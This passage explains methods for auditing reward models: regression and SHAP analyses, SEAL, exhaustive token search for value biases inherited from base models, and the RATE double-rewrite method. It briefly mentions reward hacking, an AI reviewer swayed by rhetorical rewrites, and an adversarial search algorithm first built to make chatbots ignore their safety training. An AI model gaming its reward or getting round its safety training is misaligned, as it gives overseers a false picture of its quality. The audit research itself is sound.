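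R² measures how well the whole regression fits, as the share of the variation in reward gaps that the features account for. If the reward gaps have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4 and the regression's errors have a variance of 3, R² is 0.25. A low R² means that most of the variation comes from something other than the measured features, or from a relationship the formula doesn't capture, but a coefficient can still be accurate.

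*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses R² to measure how much simple text features add to harmfulness, a more obvious explanation of the reward. The researchers trained 11 chatbots in three simulated settings, where some users wanted approval for harmful plans or agreement with their politics. An AI judge, prompted to rate answers as the user would, gave the reward, so the results don't describe a trained reward model. The regressions predicted the reward first from a separate harmfulness score, then from that score plus features such as cautious phrases, refusals, questions, opening sentiment and length.

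| Setting | R² with harmfulness only | R² with text features added |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on actions | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Therapy | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Political questions | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Text features improved the regression a good deal in the first two settings, where cautious phrases had the largest coefficient of any text feature and lowered the reward. However, the researchers chose the features after reading answers whose reward differed most from what the harmfulness score predicted, so the improvement could be smaller on new answers.

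The researchers point out that the chatbots' answers in the therapy setting were less harmful to begin with. If nearly all the answers are harmless, harmfulness can't account for much of the variation in their rewards, however strongly the judge responds to it. So the R² of 0.05 in that setting doesn't mean that the judge responds weakly to harm.

The same study also shows how a feature's name can mislead. The researchers counted words and phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand" as signs of balance, and expected them to lower the reward for users who wanted political agreement, but these words and phrases raised it. Many of the answers mentioned the opposing view but then explained why the user was right.

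A regression can use a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Verhoeven and colleagues computed 84 feature differences for each preference pair and trained a small network to predict how much probability their reward models would give to the rater's choice. They used pairs left out of the reward models' training. On pairs also held back from the network, R² was 0.52 for PRISM and 0.38 for a second dataset. The 84 readable features therefore accounted for a large part of the reward models' behaviour, though many of them were labels from other language models rather than simple counts.

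A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature, so the researchers used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. Suppose a network predicts a reward gap of 0 when given neither the length nor the number of lists, 0.6 given only the length, 0.4 given only the number of lists, and 0.8 given both. Length adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5. The number of lists adds 0.4 or 0.2, for an average of 0.3. The two values sum to the prediction of 0.8. With more features, the method averages over every possible order, or estimates that average.

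SHAP values describe individual predictions, so they can show that a feature matters for some pairs and not for others. Averaging their absolute values over many pairs gives a ranking of the features. But SHAP values explain the auditor's regression, not the reward model. If the regression uses length as a stand-in for completeness, length will get a high SHAP value whether or not the reward model responds to length. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal estimates.

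### Coefficients depend on the sample

Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear fit. They stress that these coefficients depend on which features the auditor included and which answers the auditor collected, as well as on the reward model itself.

Developers can use a regression coefficient to correct a reward model. Suppose an audit finds a length coefficient of 0.5 points per 100 words, and the developers subtract 0.5 points from each answer's score for every 100 words it contains. If they repeat the regression on the same answers, the length coefficient will be exactly zero and the others won't have changed. But a chatbot trained on the corrected scores will produce new answers, in which length, confidence and formatting may be correlated differently. A regression on these answers may therefore give a length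 coefficient other than zero.

Lamparth and colleagues showed a related problem by training a small chatbot with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy. An auditor who checked only answer length would have judged the penalty a success.

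### SEAL: a reward model before and after training

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used regression to study what a reward model learned from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 preference pairs for training helpful and harmless assistants. The study compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on three other datasets, covering web-based question answering, summaries and synthetic instructions, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF.

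GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the researchers called "spoiler" features, included eloquence, positive sentiment, refusal and whether the assistant presented itself as human. Most labels were yes or no because GPT-4 Turbo had been inconsistent when rating answers on a scale.

The regression gave each preference pair its own constant:

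reward = constant for the pair + β₁ × (label 1) + β₂ × (label 2) + … + error

Subtracting the rejected answer's equation from the chosen answer's removes the constant and leaves a regression of the reward difference on the feature differences. The researchers dropped features with a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 5 and applied a Bonferroni correction. They call each coefficient a feature imprint.

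| | Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Coefficient for eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Pairs on which the reward model agreed with the rater | 57% | 74% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the harmlessness coefficients mean that a harmless answer had about a 30% chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one before training on HH-RLHF, and an 89% chance afterwards. Both reward models scored the same answers with the same labels, so a change in the sample can't explain the difference. A change in the scale of the scores can't explain it either, because rescaling would not turn a negative coefficient positive.

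In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. These pairs provide no direct information about the harmlessness coefficient, so its estimate depends directly on at most about 43,000 pairs.

The fall in the eloquence coefficient is harder to interpret. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models label 1% of the dataset. The smaller models' labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness, but on eloquence and sentiment the labels were in some cases completely uncorrelated. The eloquence coefficient therefore reflects how GPT-4 Turbo labels eloquence, and another labelling model might have produced a different result.

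After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. Before training, it had also disagreed on 18% and had agreed on the other 8%. Noise in the raters' choices may partly explain the disagreement. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one answer, the labels matched the rater's choice 86% of the time if the reward model had agreed with the rater both before and after training, but only 34% of the time if it had disagreed both times. Either the raters made mistakes on the pairs where it disagreed both times, or the two language models judge helpfulness and harmlessness by similar standards that differ from the raters'.

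Revel and colleagues also had a language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs. They instructed it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the meaning, but some answers became more positive in tone and others less. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features the researchers tracked, only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant link to the new disagreements. The odds that the reward model would switch to disagreeing with the rater were 1.12 times as high if the rejected answer became more positive, and 1.13 times as high if the chosen answer became less positive.

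These effects are small. If the chance of such a switch were 10%, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise it to about 11%. The effects also depend on the unstable sentiment labels. They are a reason to test tone more carefully, but they don't show that a positive tone can often fool the reward model.

SEAL's coefficients may tell us little about current reward models, because the paper dates from 2024 and its reward models have 435 million parameters, compared with about 8 billion for Skywork-V2-8B. The method of comparing the same answers before and after training still applies to any reward model whose earlier version is available.

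### Using features to improve predictions

Two years after SEAL, Oprea and Bâra (2026) also worked with HH-RLHF in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. One of their ten language models was the OpenAssistant reward model that SEAL had examined after its HH-RLHF training. They built new versions of the models that received four features as extra inputs: length, toxicity, refusal and relevance. They measured relevance as the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer. They then tested whether the new versions predicted the raters' choices better, rather than asking which features explained the reward model's scores.

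They reported the results mainly as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a random chosen answer higher than a random rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model reaches 1. If the two answers come from different prompts, the arbitrary zero points can affect the result, so it also helps to know how often a model ranks the two answers in a pair correctly.

With text alone, the ten models had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74. Adding the four features raised the range to between 0.66 and 0.84. The OpenAssistant model did best in both cases, and the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 72% to 83%. Adding toxicity alone raised that model's AUC the most, from 0.74 to 0.80, followed by relevance (0.79), length (0.77) and refusal (0.76).

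These gains are surprising because most of the features barely differed between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Relevance scores were nearly identical, and so were refusal rates, at about 72% to 73%. Those rates are very high for a dataset partly about helpfulness, so the refusal measure may have counted some answers that weren't refusals. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to combinations of features that are weak on their own. This could be checked by giving the models feature values from unrelated answers, as Yeh and colleagues did with LIWC scores. Any improvement that remained might come from the changes to the model or its training.

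Oprea and Bâra also calculated SHAP values for individual words. In one pair, a user said they felt better when drunk. The chosen answer suggested deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol, and the word "alcohol" had a SHAP value of +0.72. In the rejected answer, where the assistant was glad that the user was enjoying drinking, its value was only +0.14. A word's value evidently depended on its context. The words "deep" and "breaths" had exactly the same value, as did "using" and "mindfulness", which suggests that the software scored short phrases and split the credit evenly between their words.

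Even if the improved predictions hold up, they don't show which features the original reward model used. Suppose raters prefer longer answers. Adding length as an input will improve predictions if the reward model gives length no weight, but it can also improve them if the model gives it too much weight, by cancelling some of the excess. If the model already gives length the same weight as the raters do, adding it will change nothing. An auditor has to examine the original model's own scores to tell these cases apart.

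## Which words do reward models score highest?

Exhaustive token search has a reward model score every possible one-token answer to a prompt, whereas a regression can only compare answers that someone has collected. Christian and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", submitted each token in the model's vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the tokens by score.

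A reward model's vocabulary depends on its base model, the existing language model that developers turn into a reward model by replacing its final layer and training it on preference pairs. Meta's open Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. Both vocabularies include English words, word fragments, text in other languages, emoji and code. Scoring every token is feasible, but scoring every two-token answer would take more than 16 billion runs even with the smaller vocabulary.

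Every answer responds to the same prompt, so their scores can be compared directly even though each prompt's zero point is arbitrary. Every answer is also one token long, so length can't explain the differences in score. Other surface features, such as capitalization, still vary. One Llama-based reward model gave "LOVE" 3.25 points, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. It gave "freedom" 3.36, so the gap between "freedom" and "love" was about as large as the gap between "LOVE" and "love".

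Christian and colleagues searched ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, for their highest- and lowest-scoring words. One developer had made two of the models, one on each base, using the same preference data. The Gemma-based one scored "LOVE" highest, with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

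This pair makes the two families look more different than they are. Versions of "love" came first in all four Gemma-based models and in four of the six Llama-based ones, while "freedom" came first in only one Llama-based model.

### Sentiment, framing and familiar words

When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, words with a higher value on the AFINN sentiment list generally received higher scores, as expected. Christian and colleagues fitted separate lines for positive and negative words. The line for positive words was steeper in eight of the ten models, meaning their scores distinguished more sharply among positive words. When the question asked for the "best" thing instead, this was true of nine models.

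Asking for the worst thing ever reversed the relationship, so negative words scored higher. On average, the line was also steeper for negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this steeper slope. The researchers suggest that asking raters which answer is better, rather than which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. The one-word results give only limited support for this, because "war" and "cancer" are both useless answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and there is little reason for a reward model to score them differently.

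Noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions, while code fragments and the names of some groups of people scored badly on both. In one Gemma-based model, "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians" were among the tokens with the lowest combined scores. Christian and colleagues suspect that such names appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers, so that training meant to make chatbots harmless teaches reward models to penalise the names themselves. An audit that used only sentiment lists would probably have missed this, because group names are not sentiment words.

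The researchers also compared the reward models with a human standard, using data from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The data covered about 7,500 items and 1.8 million choices. When the reward models scored the same items, the average rank correlation between a model and the volunteers was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means a model and the volunteers put about 64% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

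The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the volunteers and about 6,600th among the models. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the volunteers were not a representative sample and saw pictures alongside the names, but those factors don't easily explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

Christian and colleagues also found that, after accounting for sentiment, more frequent words scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question, two for "best" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency in English is weak evidence of whether it is a good answer, but it affects how likely a language model is to produce the word. The researchers therefore suspected that the reward scores partly reflected how likely the base model was to produce each word.

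Whether two reward models shared a base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers.

That figure takes only the base model into account. The 2025 analysis also included how close two models were on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2. In the best-fitting regression, leaderboard position had a coefficient of 0.69 and the base model only 0.05. These factors are hard to separate with ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based ones were in the top five and all the Llama-based ones were between 10th and 20th. The regression therefore isn't enough to determine how much the base model matters.

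### Agency and communion

The 2026 study measured the apparent contrast between "freedom" and "love" using word lists for two kinds of values, agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships). Christian and colleagues used 263 words from these lists and 2,040 from the second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Some agency and communion entries are word stems, such as "win" followed by any ending. The researchers wrote out plausible completions by hand because automatic matching would have counted "winter" and "wing" as agency words.

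The researchers also varied the question, combining three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word to make 27 positive prompts. Another 27 prompts asked for the worst thing. For each reward model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the reverse was true for communion words. The differences were consistent, but the groups overlapped a great deal. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.4 gives a random member of the higher group a 61% chance of scoring above a random member of the lower one.

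On the negative prompts, which asked about the worst thing ever, the difference between the families reversed for agency, communion and care, though not for the other moral concerns. This reversal helps rule out a simpler explanation, that a reward model gives agency words high scores whatever the question, perhaps because its base model produces them often. Such a model would also rank those words high on the negative prompts.

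| Words about | Family that ranked them higher as the best thing | Family that ranked them higher as the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Purity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |

The results for authority, loyalty and purity are therefore weaker evidence of a difference in values. For example, Llama-based models may score words about authority higher without treating authority as especially good.

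The finding on agency and communion is a comparison between the two model families. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those in Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, so these results don't show that Llama-based reward models score freedom above love in general.

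The ten models also differed in size, training data and training method. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. To find out whether the base model was responsible, Christian and colleagues examined the base models themselves and then trained their own reward models.

### The same pattern in the base models

A base model gives each token a probability of coming next, not a reward score. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same prompts and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by this probability. On positive prompts, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher than Gemma did and the communion nouns lower. Both differences reversed on negative prompts.

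This pattern appeared both in the versions of the models that developers had trained to follow instructions and in the earlier pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text. The difference therefore existed before anyone trained the models as assistants or reward models.

The researchers then looked for the largest differences between the two base models across the whole vocabulary, without choosing any words in advance. They did this by running the mathematics of RLHF backwards. The formula given earlier uses reward scores to work out how training ideally changes a chatbot's probabilities. Solving it for the score gives

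score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

The formula recovers the reward that would turn an old model into a new one. This reward is called implicit because no separate reward model has to produce it. The two models don't need a shared training history. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Llama wasn't trained this way, but the calculation describes how the two models differ.

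The raw formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever use. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 40%. Llama's probability is 8 times as high, and the logarithm of 8 is 2.1. If a fragment of code has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in 100 million in Llama, the ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2, so the fragment would rank far above "Freedom".

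To fix this, the researchers multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in the old model, and q is its probability in the new one. "Freedom" now scores 0.225 × 2.1, or about 0.47, while the code fragment scores less than one ten-millionth.

The researchers tested whether the method could recover a difference they had planted. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer questions about the greatest thing with one of ten authority-related words, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. On prompts left out of the training, those ten words had the ten highest weighted scores. The unweighted formula did not recover them all. Three alternative formulas did as well as the chosen one when the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, so the result doesn't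 depend on the exact weighting.

When the researchers compared the real Gemma and Llama models on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, among the roughly 85,500 tokens the models share. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. The symbol for bold type scored lowest, which means that Gemma was more likely than Llama to begin its answer in bold. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

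The rest of the list fits this pattern less well. "Friend", a communion word, had the sixth-highest score and so was more typical of Llama. The list also contained fragments such as "Har", which may be the beginning of "Harmony", another communion word. Because the weighting emphasises likely answers, the list mostly reflects each model's top replies to one question. It is good evidence that the models differ on "Freedom" and "Love", but weaker evidence that they differ on agency and communion as a whole.

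Implicit rewards also differ from the scores of a trained reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models on the same preference pairs. They found that implicit rewards depended more on an answer's specific tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one answer could leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. Implicit rewards were also less accurate than the trained models' scores on paraphrased or translated answers. An implicit preference for the token "Freedom" may therefore not extend to a sentence that praises independence in other words.

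### Training on identical data

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their base model. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same roughly 77,000 preference pairs, with the same settings. They repeated the token search on copies of each model saved every 1,000 steps.

The gap between the two models was widest at the start of training. The Gemma-based model then raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "decision". The preference data therefore brought the two models' scores closer together, but the ranks settled about a third of the way through training, and part of the gap remained.

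Since the data and settings were identical, the remaining gap must come from the base models, but it could be due to any of several differences between them, such as their pretraining text, their size or how they split words into tokens. The researchers also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might have removed more of the base model's influence.

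In a second series of runs, the researchers used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models shrank as the number of pairs grew, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

That estimate didn't hold for a third family, Alibaba's Qwen. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two didn't narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs, and may have widened. The gap remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs from the other dataset.

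Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, are another exception. They still differed strikingly on agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had added a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that helps a reward model keep its base model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues think the regulariser may also have preserved the base models' biases, but they didn't test this separately. The result therefore doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few to remove these differences in ordinary training.

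The content of the preference pairs may matter as much as their number. Most pairs are about unrelated topics, and a comparison of two answers about tax law gives a reward model little reason to change how it ranks "love" and "freedom". A preference can also persist when the training data addresses it directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots a leaning toward Democratic or Republican answers to survey questions, then trained them on comparisons that favoured each side equally often. The chatbots stayed close to their original leaning. Removing a strong leaning with comparisons required a clear majority favouring the other side, but training the chatbots to imitate a balanced set of answers also removed it.

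Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also found that the base model had a lasting effect on chatbots. They trained Qwen and Llama chatbots on the same feedback data and tested them on small social dilemmas. In one, someone asks a speaker how their cake tasted, and the chatbot chooses what the speaker would say, given how many stars the speaker privately gave the cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each chatbot gave to being informative and to being kind. The feedback data shifted these weights, mostly in the first quarter of training, but they generally remained different between the two model families.

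In their study, Qwen usually gave less weight to kindness than Llama did, which is surprising because the Qwen reward model favoured communion words most. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used models of different sizes and measured different things. But the comparison suggests that a high communion score may not mean a reward model, or a chatbot trained with it, will favour warmth toward users.

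### From one word to a full reply

Reward models normally score whole paragraphs, and one-word answers are rare in their training data. The evidence that the one-word findings extend to longer answers comes from the 2025 study, in which Christian and colleagues used an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. Other researchers had developed the algorithm to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them for others that it estimates will improve the result. It may miss the best possible answer, but it can handle answers far too long for an exhaustive search.

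Some results resembled the one-word rankings. One high-scoring answer to a question about the best thing ever contained "authentic Love", and others stressed that the question was subjective. Strings of code again scored lowest. The 2026 paper describes these results as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings extend to longer answers.

However, the researchers ran these searches on only one reward model, built on Gemma 2 2B. Without a Llama-based model for comparison, we can't tell from the longer answers whether the difference in agency and communion persists. They also didn't formally test whether the framing results carried over.

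The searches also suggest that other features may matter more in longer answers. The token "LOVE" scored about 4.6 in this model, and 9.0 with a symbol for bold type on each side. That increase is about four times the 1.1-point gap between "freedom" and "love" in the Llama-based model from the same developer. The two models' scales may not be comparable, but the effects of formatting, length and accuracy could easily outweigh a modest preference for one value.

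The high-scoring strings were often ungrammatical and full of emoji, unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. Training discourages such answers by penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting probabilities. The 2026 paper nevertheless says that the differences in the highest-scoring tokens show up in chatbots' behaviour. That is plausible because training favours high-scoring answers, but the researchers didn't check it by training a chatbot with the reward models. They measured reward scores and base-model probabilities.

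A better test would use realistic replies. Suppose a user has to choose between a promotion abroad and staying near an ageing parent. An auditor could write two replies of the same length, tone and formatting, one leaning toward the promotion and the other toward staying. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on identical data would score both. If the one-word findings carry over, the gap between the promotion reply's score and the other reply's score should favour the promotion more in the Llama-based model. Counting agency and communion words would be a poor substitute for this test, since both replies would have to mention the career and the parent.

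Even a clear result would not explain how the preference passes from the base model to the reward model. Christian and colleagues say that explaining this will take tools that examine a model's internals. The reward model may give higher scores to whatever its base model would have been likely to write. The bias should then extend to subjects unrelated to values, and the higher scores of common words are weak evidence for this. Alternatively, the base model's activations may already link "freedom" more closely than "love" to things people approve of, and preference training may build on this link. Both explanations could produce the same ranking of words, so an audit of that ranking alone can't distinguish between them.

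## Does a feature raise the reward, or only accompany it?

Suppose a reward model gives cheerful answers higher scores than gloomy ones. The cheerful answers may also differ in ways other than tone. A regression can adjust for differences in length, but not for differences that nobody measured. An auditor can instead run an experiment, changing only the tone of an answer and measuring how far the score moves. Language models can now rewrite thousands of answers cheaply, but they rarely change only what they are asked to change, and much of the research on this method addresses this problem.

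### Average treatment effects

The effect of a feature on one answer is the answer's score with the feature minus its score without it. The average over a set of answers is called the average treatment effect (ATE), a term from medical trials in which the "treatment" is usually a drug:

ATE = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

The auditor starts with only one of the two versions. If a chatbot wrote a gloomy answer, nobody has written the counterfactual, a cheerful answer that is otherwise the same.

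The average treatment effect (ATE) can hide opposite effects, so *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) also calculates the effect separately for answers that have the feature and answers that lack it. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a safety warning. Most of them are about medicines, and removing the warning would lower their scores by 1 point on average. The other 80 are mostly poems and computer code, and adding a warning would lower their scores by 0.5 on average. The effect of a warning is then +1 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, so the ATE is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2. An auditor who reported only the ATE would describe a slight penalty for warnings, although this reward model favours them in answers where they are appropriate, such as those about medicines.

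A feature's effect on answers that lack it is usually the more useful one for predicting reward hacking, because a chatbot in training can raise its score by adding the feature to those answers.

### What else a rewrite changes

Reber and colleagues created the missing versions by telling GPT-4o to make an answer longer or more negative, for example, and to change nothing else. But it also corrected typos, removed stray HTML tags from film reviews, tidied the layout and made casual writing slightly formal. When an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered the question instead of rewriting it, until the researchers added an instruction not to.

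If the auditor compares the original answer with its rewrite, they attribute the effect of every change to the feature. Suppose a gloomy answer with several typos scores 1.0, and a cheerful rewrite without typos scores 1.8. Some of the 0.8-point difference may come from removing the typos rather than from cheerfulness.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, is a method for removing this error. It has five steps:

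1. Label each answer as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer into the opposite state.
3. Have the same model rewrite that rewrite back into the original state.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

For an answer that originally lacked the feature, the formula is

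effect = score of first rewrite (feature added) − score of second rewrite (feature removed again)

For an answer that originally had the feature, it is

effect = score of second rewrite (feature restored) − score of first rewrite (feature removed)

Neither formula uses the original answer's score. In the example, suppose the language model turns the cheerful rewrite gloomy again and the result scores 1.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the difference between their scores, 0.2, is a better estimate of how much cheerfulness raises the reward. The gloomy answer gained the other 0.6 points just from being rewritten.

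The method assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that fixes typos when it makes an answer cheerful must leave the text equally clean when it makes an answer gloomy. The method also assumes that these changes add to the reward without interacting with anything else, so fixing the typos must be worth 0.6 points in both cheerful and gloomy answers. Each rewrite's score is then the sum of a part for tone and topic and a part for tidiness. The tidiness part is the same on average in both rewrites, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

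Strictly, the first assumption also requires the rewriter to treat all originals alike, however messy they are. GPT-4o didn't always do this. In one film review full of typos, it corrected the opening sentence but left "teh" and "taht" in the rest. Those typos were also in the second rewrite, so their effects still cancelled out. In practice, the method only requires the two rewrites to be equally messy on average.

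### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, so that these would score lower for an unrelated reason. One of them began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. After a second rewrite, the review began with "It" again and still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect.

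In the full results, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in average scores both moved further from zero as the researchers misspelled a larger share of the words. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

For a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, since length should barely affect its output. They picked about 9,000 film reviews in different mixtures, from one in which half of the positive reviews were long to one in which all were. The plain comparison's estimate changed a lot with the mixture. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the share of long positive reviews rose.

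In a third test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, using 5,148 answers and varying how often the helpful ones were also complex. The plain comparison's estimate grew with this overlap, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. This is weaker evidence than the first two tests because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness, so a method that was wrong by the same amount every time would also have passed.

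### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time. The plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons.

OffsetBias is a reward model designed to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one, including a preference for longer responses. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

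The paper includes one complete, randomly chosen example for each of the four features. The scores in these examples range from about 0.06 to 0.16, so a difference of 0.01 is not negligible.

| Feature | Topic of the answer | Effect suggested by one rewrite | Effect suggested by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Why people shake their limbs after stretching | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| Positive sentiment | A review of a film set in India | +0.023 | +0.023 |
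| Complexity | Whether a text on separation anxiety is biased | +0.007 | +0.009 |
| Helpfulness | Hit songs of the early 2000s | +0.043 | +0.009 |

For the answer about stretching, the second rewrite reverses the sign of the length effect. The longer version scored higher than the original, but the shortened version of that longer text scored highest. The paper also gives scores for eight other randomly chosen length examples. Across these eight, the estimated effect of being longer averages 0.019 points with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for a precise estimate, but they show that most of an apparent length effect can disappear with a second rewrite.

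### When the errors don't cancel

The example about songs shows how RATE can fail. The original answer listed five songs, and GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to a single sentence with no songs. The second rewrite works only from the first, so when GPT-4o was told to make that sentence helpful again, it wrote a friendlier introduction to a list but no list. The estimate of 0.009 therefore measures the value of a friendlier introduction. Seven of the paper's eight shorter helpfulness examples started with a helpful answer, and in three of those seven, the "restored" version scored lower than the unhelpful one. Some of the gap between RATE and the plain comparison on helpfulness may thus come from lost information rather than a corrected bias.

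Changing the tone can also change the facts. One answer explained what a criminal justice degree can prepare students for. The negative rewrite described the degree as "unable" to prepare them, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the claim and scored 0.109. Rewriting twice can't correct this error, since only the negative version is false. The estimated effect of 0.070, the difference between the two rewrites, therefore combines the effects of a gloomier tone and a wrong answer. For neutral text, the instruction may not make sense. GPT-4o described clothes as "frustratingly square" when asked for a negative version of a question about folding them.

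Other research suggests that removing a feature is generally harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), the AI judge GPT-5-mini rated the quality of plain rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.38, and those that removed one averaged 7.97. A more guided procedure raised the averages to 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. If removal tends to leave traces of the feature, the two versions will be too similar and the estimated effect too small.

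An auditor can also rewrite the original twice, once to strengthen the feature and once to weaken it. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) did this with research papers, making their evidence sound stronger or weaker. For one AI reviewer, the share of papers rated at least a weak accept rose by 8.3 percentage points after the strengthening rewrite, but also by 3.3 points after the weakening one. Apparently the rewriter's prose raised this reviewer's ratings whatever its slant. The 5-point difference between the two rewrites is therefore a fairer estimate of the slant's effect than either figure alone.

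The second assumption can fail too. Cheerfulness might add 0.2 points to a tidy answer and nothing to one full of typos. Since both of RATE's versions are tidy, its estimate would be 0.2, which is accurate for polished chatbot answers but too high for the messy originals.

### The special case of length

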